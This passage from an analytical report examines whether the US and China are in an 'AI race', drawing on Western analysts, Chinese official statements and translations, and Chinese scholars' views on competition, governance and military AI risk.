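This lobbying does not show that the story is false. Facebook had a strong incentive to exaggerate Chinese competition in 2018, yet within a few years Chinese-owned TikTok was one of its main rivals. Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project has held up much worse. Facebook and Altman both had something to gain, so their motives cannot explain why one warning was more accurate than the other. Explaining the difference requires looking at what Chinese companies and officials did.

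The evidence that American companies spread and used the story is also stronger than the evidence that they made it up. Transformer itself dates the fear of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal helps get things done in Washington. That suggests the companies' audience was already worried. The companies also disagree about what the race requires, as the dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia over chip sales shows. A single industry campaign therefore seems unlikely, and the dispute also shows that the aim of beating China settles little about policy.

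It is also hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved. The study of the Senate hearings comes closest to showing influence, because witnesses made the connection before senators did. But a senator who repeats a witness's point may have believed it already, and elected politicians have their own reasons to look tough on China.

Some critics go well beyond the evidence. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, treats the Chinese threat as purely a performance by technology executives and White House officials to justify an unpopular industry. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. This opposition gives companies a motive to talk about China, but it has no bearing on what China can do.

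Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke more carefully deny only that China is racing to AGI, and call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Even that denial needs qualifying, because some Chinese companies do say that they want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. Transformer responds that Chinese companies spend far less on AGI, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a young company that depends on investors, so its funding is weak evidence about Alibaba or ByteDance, which can pay for research out of their other businesses. Transformer offers stronger evidence that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to concentrate the country's computing power, as any state project to build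 AGI would require.

Critics of the race story can also argue that those who want to act on it bear the burden of proof. Arbel and Tokson quote two members of Trump's cabinet who cite the race as a reason to accept less safety. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause to work on safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users). If officials take chances with dangerous systems because a rival is close behind, they should have better evidence of what the rival is doing than claims from companies that want fewer rules.

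Rendall and colleagues have a reply that doesn't depend on China's intentions. They take the prospect of AGI more seriously than many critics do, and think that AI systems that help build better AI could quickly surpass human intelligence. They argue that a race towards such systems would be dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose. The fear of being overtaken might start a war, especially if governments handed nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Or people might lose control of the systems, in which case neither country would win. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that Washington should avoid provoking it. If Beijing changed course, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument would no longer hold, while these three dangers would grow. But the fear of falling behind, on which the argument for staying ahead depends,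 would grow too.

### Several contests instead of one

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argues that the story of the race is incomplete. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in 2026, he writes that Chinese companies compete mostly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, though he accepts that they are also in a hurry to build world-class models.

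Efficiency means getting more out of limited chips and memory. Language models use an operation called attention to relate the words of a text to one another, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. DeepSeek's V3.2 model uses a "sparse" form that calculates only some of these relations. Chan writes that V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, although DeepSeek probably had far less computing power. Other Chinese companies store a model's numbers less precisely, so that it needs less memory and can run outside large data centres. Chan admits that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may account for some of these results, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of it, including DeepSeek. But Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because Chinese laboratories also publish technical reports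 with real innovations that American AI leaders acknowledge.

Chan's best-known example of adoption is Airbnb, an American company whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb's chief executive praised the model as fast and cheap. Chinese developers give models away, then charge for support and for help fitting them into a customer's business. Chan's colleague R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that many American companies feel uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones and are good enough for the work.

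Physical integration covers devices, vehicles and robots. ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE have launched a smartphone with an assistant that operates apps as a person would, to order food or book tickets, for example. The phones soon had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat, so it isn't clear how much they can do in practice. Robotaxis are more mature, and Baidu and two other Chinese companies are expanding their services in cities around the world. Chan thinks China has a sizable advantage in this field because its suppliers overlap and its factories can make hardware cheaply at scale.

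Chan sums up the difference by calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its leaders believe that AI will transform the economy, but care much less about building one system that can do everything. Chan says necessity is part of the explanation, since Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Companies without the resources to pursue AGI have good reason to say that they prefer other goals. If the shortage keeps Chinese laboratories from betting on AGI, they might start to do so once they have the chips.

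Beijing's response to US chip exports offers some evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. According to Chan, Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought whoever built it first would dominate the world, would probably have bought every chip it could. But limiting imports would also make sense for a government that expected a long race and didn't want to depend on its rival for chips. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that China isn't sprinting to AGI than that it doesn't want to reach AGI eventually.

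Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, applies the idea of several contests to grand strategy. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), he and Jim Mitre counted at least five, including contests to bring AI into national security agencies and into the wider economy. His January 2026 Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, begins with the Action Plan and its assumption of a single finish line and victor.

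Kahl separates four fields: advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the integration of AI into machines, from factory robots to weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. He writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. But he finds that the two countries' best models already differ only marginally in everyday work such as translation or routine programming. He therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper technology around the world and puts AI into its factories.

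Kahl rejects the idea of a race with one winner, but he thinks that selling China the H200 could help Chinese companies in the fields where they are strong. His position on chips is therefore closer to Anthropic's than to Nvidia's. He wants the United States to prepare for a long competition and, while it lasts, to work with China on the risks that both countries face.

### When several contests add up to one rivalry

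People who reject the idea of a single race often still use the language of racing. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* denies that AI has a threshold that would give one country a decisive advantage, but says China is probably ahead in the race to spread AI through the economy. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no race with a clear end point but still wants the United States to "win the AI future" by building more power and reviving its factories. On this view, the rivalry is wider than before and may never end.

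Several small contests can also matter a great deal for power. Edelman recalls government meetings about 5G mobile networks where officials despaired because the United States relied on hardware made elsewhere. European governments now have similar worries about AI. They fear that Washington could cut off the American models their companies depend on, and that Chinese models carry security risks. A country that supplies others with models or robots therefore gains influence over them, whether or not it ever builds AGI. Edelman also thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China than in the United States. He sees a political and economic imperative behind it in China, while he thinks American politicians mostly use it to justify policies after the fact.

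Chan and Kahl could accept all this, since neither denies the rivalry. Dividing it into separate contests gives them a better idea of what to do. Chan suggests, for example, that the United States might respond to China's success with free models by subsidising open American ones. Building a bigger data centre or weakening safety rules for the most advanced systems would do little to help. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* notes that governments and companies are investing billions in the race without a clear vision of what winning would look like. If a government specifies which contest it wants to win, it can at least check whether its policies are working.

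A more serious objection is that the contests might not stay separate. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which takes Anthropic's idea of a self-reinforcing lead further. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, a country with even a small lead could become impossible to catch, and so win the other contests as well. If they are right, Kahl's four fields are a single race, which the country leading at the frontier would win. Kahl and Chan published their articles before Amodei's September 2026 warning about recursive self-improvement.

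Against this, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* expects rivals to copy any breakthrough, noting that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike atomic bombs, might help design its successors. Bauschard's point that better drones would still need factories is a stronger reason for doubt, because China has great industrial capacity. According to The Cipher Brief, it accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. This makes a lead of a few months in AI models unlikely to be decisive, but it is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, which don't need factories.

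The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) that there are two real races, one between about five American companies and another between the United States and China, and that both are barely under control. He agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke about the companies but not about the two countries. He calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, not for America to go faster. This means negotiating with Beijing, as Kahl and contributors to The Wire China also recommend.

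## What the Chinese government and state media say

Chinese officials have said much the same things about AI since 2023. They describe AI as a good that all countries should share, American export controls as an attempt to contain China, and the "China threat" as a false story used to justify those controls. They say global rules for AI should come from bodies open to every country, above all the United Nations.

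At home, the same leaders tell party officials to win an advantage in AI and seize the commanding heights of technology. Foreign analysts disagree about whether this shows that their talk of sharing is insincere.

### The official position since 2023

Xi Jinping announced China's first global proposal on AI, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in October 2023, a year after the first sweeping American chip controls. He announced it at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General within a week (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Beijing argued in the Initiative that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed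 "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The Initiative names no country, but the chip controls were the obvious target. Beijing was rejecting the idea of dividing countries into camps over AI, at least when the camp is a group of democracies.

The Initiative is much weaker evidence that China doesn't want an arms race. Its one sentence on military AI calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude", but doesn't rule out any weapon. Some passages would restrain China too if anyone enforced them. The Initiative opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs, and calls for AI always to remain under human control. It proposes no way for countries to check on one another.

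In July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The contrast between the titles makes Beijing look more cooperative. In the plan, Beijing calls AI "an international public good". Most of the 13 points concern supplying AI: data centres, clean power, shared data sets and training, especially for the Global South (the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). On safety, Beijing proposed risk testing, sharing information about threats, and platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. It wanted the UN to be the main channel for global rules and supported a new UN scientific panel and a new, regular UN dialogue on AI governance.

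Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that AI might become the "exclusive game" of a few countries or companies. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, took this as a reference to the United States and companies such as OpenAI.

A year later Xi gave the keynote himself, titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about export controls. That wording leaves room for some security restrictions, which Beijing also imposes. According to the United States Studies Centre, Beijing told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies in 2025 not to buy Nvidia chips, citing alleged security and remote access concerns. In the Action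 Plan it asked only for the free flow of "non-sensitive" technology. Beijing and Washington therefore both accept that security can justify restrictions, and Xi gave no test for when a restriction goes too far.

Xi's promises to developing countries were more specific. Over five years, China would offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. On the same day, several government departments issued an action plan covering eight areas of cooperation, including data, computing power and open source, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Other governments can check whether China keeps these promises, but they are modest, with only about 1,000 training places a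 year for the whole developing world.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has acted on its words most fully through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it is headquartered. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University lists seven more countries that signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. None of the members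 named in these reports belongs to the European Union or the G7.

WAICO is somewhat at odds with Beijing's earlier position. In 2023 Beijing supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, but it then founded WAICO outside the UN system, as the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global noted in *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Caixin Global also described the new body as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure.

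China will probably have more influence in WAICO, which it proposed and hosts, than it would in a UN agency. How much more depends on who votes and who pays, and the ministry's announcement of the signing didn't cover either. Chinese officials could reply that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, that Western governments have set up their own AI bodies, and that the July signatures show WAICO is open to other countries.

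### How state media describe Chinese progress

State media describe Chinese AI as open, accessible to poor countries and nearly as good as American AI. In *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, Wang (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Michael Spence as saying there is "almost no measurable difference" in performance between the two countries' AI. Wang also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, but acknowledges that the United States still leads in frontier research, large-scale models and computing power.

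Wang also quotes Zhu Min, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, who says the United States is trying to build superintelligence, while China judges AI by what it does for the economy and for daily life. Kyle Chan describes Chinese priorities in a similar way, but in China Daily the contrast also makes any remaining American lead look less important. State media do still use the language of racing. Wang writes in the article's first sentence that China and the United States "race to expand" their AI capabilities.

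People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, gave the fullest version of the account on 25 June. It said China had more AI patents than any other country, over 6,000 AI companies and a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177.5 billion). Its examples of help for other countries are smaller, practical uses of AI that don't need a frontier model: a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar, mining software in Thailand, and MAZU for Djibouti and Mongolia.

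People's Daily Online also writes that AI shouldn't become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". This generous-sounding line replaces the division between democracies and autocracies with one between rich countries and the Global South, and China counts itself a friend of the Global South. After Xi's speech in July, state media focused on China's own role. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026) claimed in its headline that the world was looking to China for solutions, and Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026) reported that the international community had "spoken highly" of China's contributions.

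The first of the June article's three parts attacks the "China AI Threat" narrative. It argues that Americans exaggerate the danger to justify sanctions, protect American companies' market share and rally allies against China. Its best evidence is a report by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found that a group called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to promote American AI and present China's as a threat. Western critics of the race story make a similar argument about lobbying. In both cases, a claim can be true even if a paid campaign promotes it.

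People's Daily Online also describes very different things as parts of one smear campaign. Besides the influencers, it lists Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies took its data "illegally" and a bill in Congress to restrict research links with China. It puts "illegally" in quotation marks but does not otherwise respond to Anthropic's accusation.

The article appeared a month after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, and it accuses the American critics of putting up barriers to those talks. Chen Qi of Tsinghua University, one of four Chinese academics it quotes, calls competition between the two countries understandable and suggests they start by cooperating in "non-sensitive areas". His proposal is much less ambitious than the article's talk of AI for all mankind.

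### What officials hear at home

The most useful domestic text is the official summary of the Politburo's study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. The Politburo, made up of the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, regularly holds study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. At this one, Xi called for self-reliance (自立自强) and told officials to "firmly grasp the initiative" in the development and governance of AI. He also told them to concentrate the country's resources on its weak points, especially high-end chips and basic software.

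The summary also reads differently depending on the translation. Xi said that China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to 占领先机、赢得优势. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translates this phrase as "take the lead and gain an advantage" in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) has "seize this critical moment and win superiority", and CSET writes in its introduction that Xi stressed the importance of "achieving superiority in AI". The word 优势 is the ordinary Chinese for "advantage", and Xi uses it elsewhere for China's comparative advantages. "Superiority" makes him sound closer to seeking dominance. CSET's version also lacks a sentence, found in the Chinese text that CSIS reproduces, in which Xi admits to shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies.

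Competition is just as prominent in the statements of 2026. On 30 January the Politburo studied "future industries" such as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. Xi (2026) spoke of seizing the commanding heights of science, technology and industry in *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, a speech later printed in the party journal Qiushi. He called for "extraordinary measures" to solve "chokepoint" problems, the Chinese term for dependence on technology that foreigners can cut off. When he visited a Beijing technology park ten days later, a commentary on the news site Huanqiu, *开局之年首次考察,习近平总书记关注科技自立自强* (2026), urged China to change lanes and overtake, warning that it could otherwise fall back into a cycle of catching up and dropping behind.

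On 8 July, Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing. He listed AI and chips among the fields for major state projects. In the full Chinese text, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed, he also said China should promote its own proposals on governing technology and gain more influence over international rules. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), leaves that passage out.

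State media sometimes choose milder English for such phrases. The English for the January session comes from Xinhua's *Xi stresses breakthroughs in developing industries of the future* (2026), and the English for the April 2025 session comes from China Daily's report of Xi's remarks, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025).

| Occasion | Chinese wording | Close translation | English in state media |
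|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo on AI, April 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势 | get ahead early and win an advantage | "gain first-mover advantage, secure competitive edge" |
| Politburo on future industries, January 2026 | 抢占科技和产业制高点 | seize the commanding heights of science, technology and industry | "gaining a competitive edge in science, technology and industry" |
| Science conference, July 2026 | 提升国际规则制定话语权和影响力 | gain a greater say and more influence in making international rules | left out |

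Only the January wording is clearly softer in English. China Daily put the competitive aim of April 2025 directly under its headline, where foreign readers could see it. The English report in July looks more suspicious because it leaves out both the words about a greater say and the promotion of Chinese proposals. But Xinhua's shorter Chinese report, on the same page of Hubei Daily, also drops the words about a greater say, though it keeps the proposals. An editor may have been cutting a long speech. These texts leave no doubt that Beijing has these ambitions, but they are weak evidence that it hides them from foreigners.

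The difference is much larger on military matters. Chinese strategists call the spread of AI through weapons, surveillance and command "intelligentization" (智能化). In his report to the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces, but he didn't mention military AI in Shanghai in 2026. Descriptions of the science prizes awarded on 8 July differed in a similar way. In Chinese, the party leadership thanked the winners for their contributions to defence modernization, among other things. One of the two top prizes went to Ben De, who developed China's first fire-control radar of its type for aircraft. Xinhua's English coverage described him only as a researcher at an electronics company.

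### Two readings of the difference

Many outside analysts think the cooperative language serves China's competitive aims. The United States Studies Centre suggests that Beijing may use talk of the UN and shared development to reduce opposition to its global ambitions in AI. Deutsche Welle's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the Shanghai speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford's DigiChina project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks free models serve the same purpose.

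Xi's instruction on 8 July to seek a greater say over rules supports this reading, as does the decision to put WAICO outside the UN. Qiushi's commentary of 15 July, *Win the Tough Battle to Build a Science and Technology Power* (2026), offers weaker support, in that its title sounds military and it came out two days before Xi spoke of a symphony. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina suggests a harder test of sincerity. Xi says that AI shouldn't erode other countries' cultural uniqueness, but Taiwan is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

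On the other reading, Beijing wants to develop AI, keep it secure and share some of it, and sees no contradiction between these aims. The best evidence is that Xi also talks about cooperation and risk to party leaders. At the April 2025 session, after the remarks about winning an advantage, he said that AI could be an international public good, that it brought unprecedented risks, and that China should help the Global South. In January 2026, according to the closing part of the Chinese text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), he told officials to prepare for technology slipping out of control (技术失控) and to work with other countries on shared standards. In the same speech he warned local officials not to follow trends blindly and burn money. If his concern about losing control were meant only for foreigners, he would have had little reason to raise it with the Politburo six months before he raised it in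 Shanghai.

American policy has similarly mixed aims. The Trump administration wants global dominance in AI, promotes American technology as a benefit to its partners, and has agreed to safety talks with China. Bessent saw no conflict between staying ahead and keeping humans in charge of military operations. Americans who accept his view can't consistently treat Xi's wish for an advantage as proof that his offers are insincere. The comparison is limited because Washington openly says it wants to win, while Beijing tells other countries that nobody should try to.

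The second reading fits the texts better, and it is compatible with self-interest. A government can want safe AI and also expect safety talks to raise its standing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders paid little attention to the safety of the underlying models while those models lagged. She thinks the leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns now that the models are near the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

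It is also unclear what Xi means by control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the Shanghai speech contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She notes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean politically obedient, safe from hackers or free of foreign technology, and she isn't sure that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI the way Western safety researchers do.

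So far, the offers to other countries have required little sacrifice from Beijing, and some may win customers for Chinese companies. Restricting China's open models would reveal more about Beijing's priorities, since Xi has promised openness and Chinese influence abroad depends partly on free models. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might limit access to some of these models. Even then, the motive might be unclear, because the aim could be to prevent accidents or to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad.

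## What Chinese scholars and AI developers say

Chinese scholars disagree about AI more openly than Chinese officials do. Some want both countries to stop talking about a race, others want China to win it, and one thinks it would be enough for China not to lose. The developers of China's best models said several times in 2026 that they were short of computing power, while state media that year described the two countries as nearly level.

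### Scholars who object to the race framing

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has made the fullest Chinese case against describing AI development as a race. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she argues that this description hides how far AI in both countries still depends on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source code. She also argues that it makes speed the priority, so developers disclose less, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and governments put off working together on safety. Her third objection is that it encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile moves.

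Xiao worries most that a government will mistake an AI failure for an attack. She thinks framing AI as a race makes this more likely, because officials who already see the other country as an opponent will tend to assume the worst. This is plausible, though she gives no example of it happening. The race framing may also matter less than she suggests, since two governments that distrust each other over Taiwan or trade could misread an accident just as easily.

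In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, a March 2026 article, Xiao asks why the two countries have done so little about risks that both recognise. Part of her answer is that each government first asks whether a proposal would help the other side. They also have different ideas of trust. Western security specialists tend to think that rules and openness can build it gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a condition for starting to cooperate. If Washington offered mutual transparency as a way to create trust, Beijing might therefore see the offer as something to consider only once trust exists. Xiao thinks strategic trust over AI is out of reach for now, so she proposes steps that need very little of it, such as exchanging information about system failures, agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses and keeping a channel open for crises.

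Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors. He uses the phrase in an essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection that CISS published in June. The risks he has in mind include loss of control over advanced systems, terrorist use of AI, and deepfakes that destroy public trust. He also wants the two governments to discuss unemployment, because automation threatens jobs in both countries.

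Sun is more cautious about military AI. The two governments keep their nuclear forces secret and have no good way to check on each other, so he would start from what they have already agreed. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden said that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Sun suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to say the same, and perhaps later extending the principle to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and says AI might even have benefits there. The two countries would therefore have to agree on which uses to rule out.

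Dong Ting, also of CISS, makes the more unusual proposal that the two sides give each other a few hours to verify material such as a possibly fake video before they respond politically. Governments mostly bring up disinformation to accuse each other of it, but Dong points out that either could fall victim to a fake video that causes a crisis before anyone can check it. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which sometimes gave leaders time to think, although it settled none of their disputes.

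These proposals are modest enough that both governments could accept them, but the CISS scholars are easier on Beijing than on Washington. In her June essay, Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and asks nothing comparable of Beijing, although Xi has told his officials to win an advantage in AI. If competitive language crowds out safety work, this presumably happens in China as well.

### The fear of falling behind in military AI

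Qi Haotian of Peking University criticises both countries in his essay on military AI for Xiao and colleagues' collection. He says neither is willing to look weak, so when one deploys a new system, the other feels pressure to match it. He warns that the two could "win the race but lose security". This resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe arm themselves and so frighten one another. Qi thinks AI competition is worse, because both countries also hope to use AI to change the military balance in their favour. That is a frank claim for a Chinese scholar to make, since Beijing says it does not seek an AI arms race.

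The danger Qi describes is greatest with nuclear weapons. AI could help the stronger country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces before they could be used. If the weaker country feared this, it would have a reason to fire first. Requiring a human to make the launch decision would not remove the problem, Qi argues, because AI is also used at many earlier points, including in producing the intelligence and advice a leader relies on.

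Qi proposes a crisis channel used only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Each side would quickly tell the other when the incident happened, what was affected, how confident it was about the cause, whether there were signs of deception, and what it was doing to contain the damage. The two sides could leave arguments about blame for later. This seems more workable than a general promise to communicate, though Qi admits that recognising a common risk may not be enough to overcome suspicion.

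There is good evidence that Chinese military writers worry about American progress. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* reviews every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, with more than 800,000 Chinese characters in total. Most of their authors worked for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies. The researchers also used software to count words and to see which ones appeared next to "USA".

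Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The writers measure China's progress against America's and look for American ideas to copy. Their interest grew quickly from 2015, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology. It grew further in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that a military falling behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

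These writers generally admired the United States and wanted to catch up with it, but said much less about overtaking it. Few urged caution, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes might bring the Chinese military "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

Other researchers could repeat this search, so it is better evidence than a few striking quotations. But it covers only openly published work, and the researchers who ran it say the articles do not give the military's official position. The sample also ends in 2022, before most of the progress in Chinese language models, and writers who then hoped to catch up may now hope for more. Some of the writers also had something to gain, as did the American contractors who warned about China. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned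 defence company.

### Do the two countries want different things from AI?

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thinks the United States and China are taking different paths to AGI. He notes that nobody knows which technique will lead to AGI, when it will arrive or how it will affect society. Companies left to themselves might all pursue the same technique, and they would have little reason to deal with the social harms. Lu concludes that the state has to organise the search for AGI without picking the winning technology. His essay, also in Xiao and colleagues' collection, compares how the two countries do this.

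| | American "model-centric path" | Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path" |
|---|---|---|
| View of AGI | the ultimate goal of innovation | a basic capability to build into the economy and public services |
| Role of the state | plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies develop the technology | links computing networks and data, opens places to apply AI, and leaves room for several techniques |
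| Strengths | rapid innovation and global influence | stability and control |
| Weaknesses | reliance on one technique; concentrated computing power and data, with the ethical and security problems this brings; little room to adjust if progress stalls | rising costs of coordination; no way to predict when breakthroughs will come |

Lu says that neither path is better, but the weaknesses he lists for the American path could lead to instability, while those he lists for the Chinese path amount to expense and delay. He also makes American policy look more consistent than it is by treating White House documents since 2016 as groundwork for AGI, although Trump's advisers have disagreed about whether AGI is close.

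Lu says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, so his description of their policies as a path towards it is his own interpretation. His essay does not prove either that Beijing wants AGI or that it doesn't.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees some truth in the common formula that America does frontier research and China does applications, but calls it too binary. She discussed it in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn that her university posted in English in August. In her view, American companies mostly try to raise the limit of what models can do and build global platforms, while China ties new technology more closely to industry and national goals. But she thinks the two countries are converging, with the United States trying to catch up in power grids and industrial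 uses of AI, and China working harder on frontier models, basic research and chips.

Cai also warns against a statistic that seems to support the formula. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China, but that figure leaves out Chinese state funds and public infrastructure spending, so the gap in total investment must be smaller.

When Guancha.cn asked about China's difficulties, she listed many, the most obvious being advanced chips and the memory, packaging and software they need. China has plenty of data, but institutions keep it in inconsistent formats and find it hard to share. China also lacks senior specialists in chip design and basic algorithms. Many Chinese applications work but aren't reliable enough for industry, hospitals or banks. Some investment in computing power duplicates what already exists. Foreign customers worry about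 data security and intellectual property as well as model performance. Several of these problems concern diffusion, where many foreign analysts think China is strongest.

Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, much more readily accepts the formula that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", or making original breakthroughs, and strong at going "from 1 to 10", or turning them into products on a large scale. In a September 2025 article, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he blames the weakness on a tradition that values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake, a sweeping claim that is hard to test. His fieldwork is more persuasive. Over two years, his team visited companies and research institutions in two of China's richest regions and found that people there rated Chinese technology lower than the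 public did.

Huang concludes that the United States wants to win, but that for China "not losing" would amount to a win. He argues that China should keep up in the most urgent technologies rather than try to match the United States in everything. He advises against overinvesting in basic research, and wants hospitals, schools and state-owned companies to become customers for Chinese AI. He also wants China to stay open to foreign technology even if other countries do not, because a nationalist label would put off foreign buyers. Huang's advice differs from Xi's call that April for self-reliance, which Huang does not mention.

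### How Cai explains American policy

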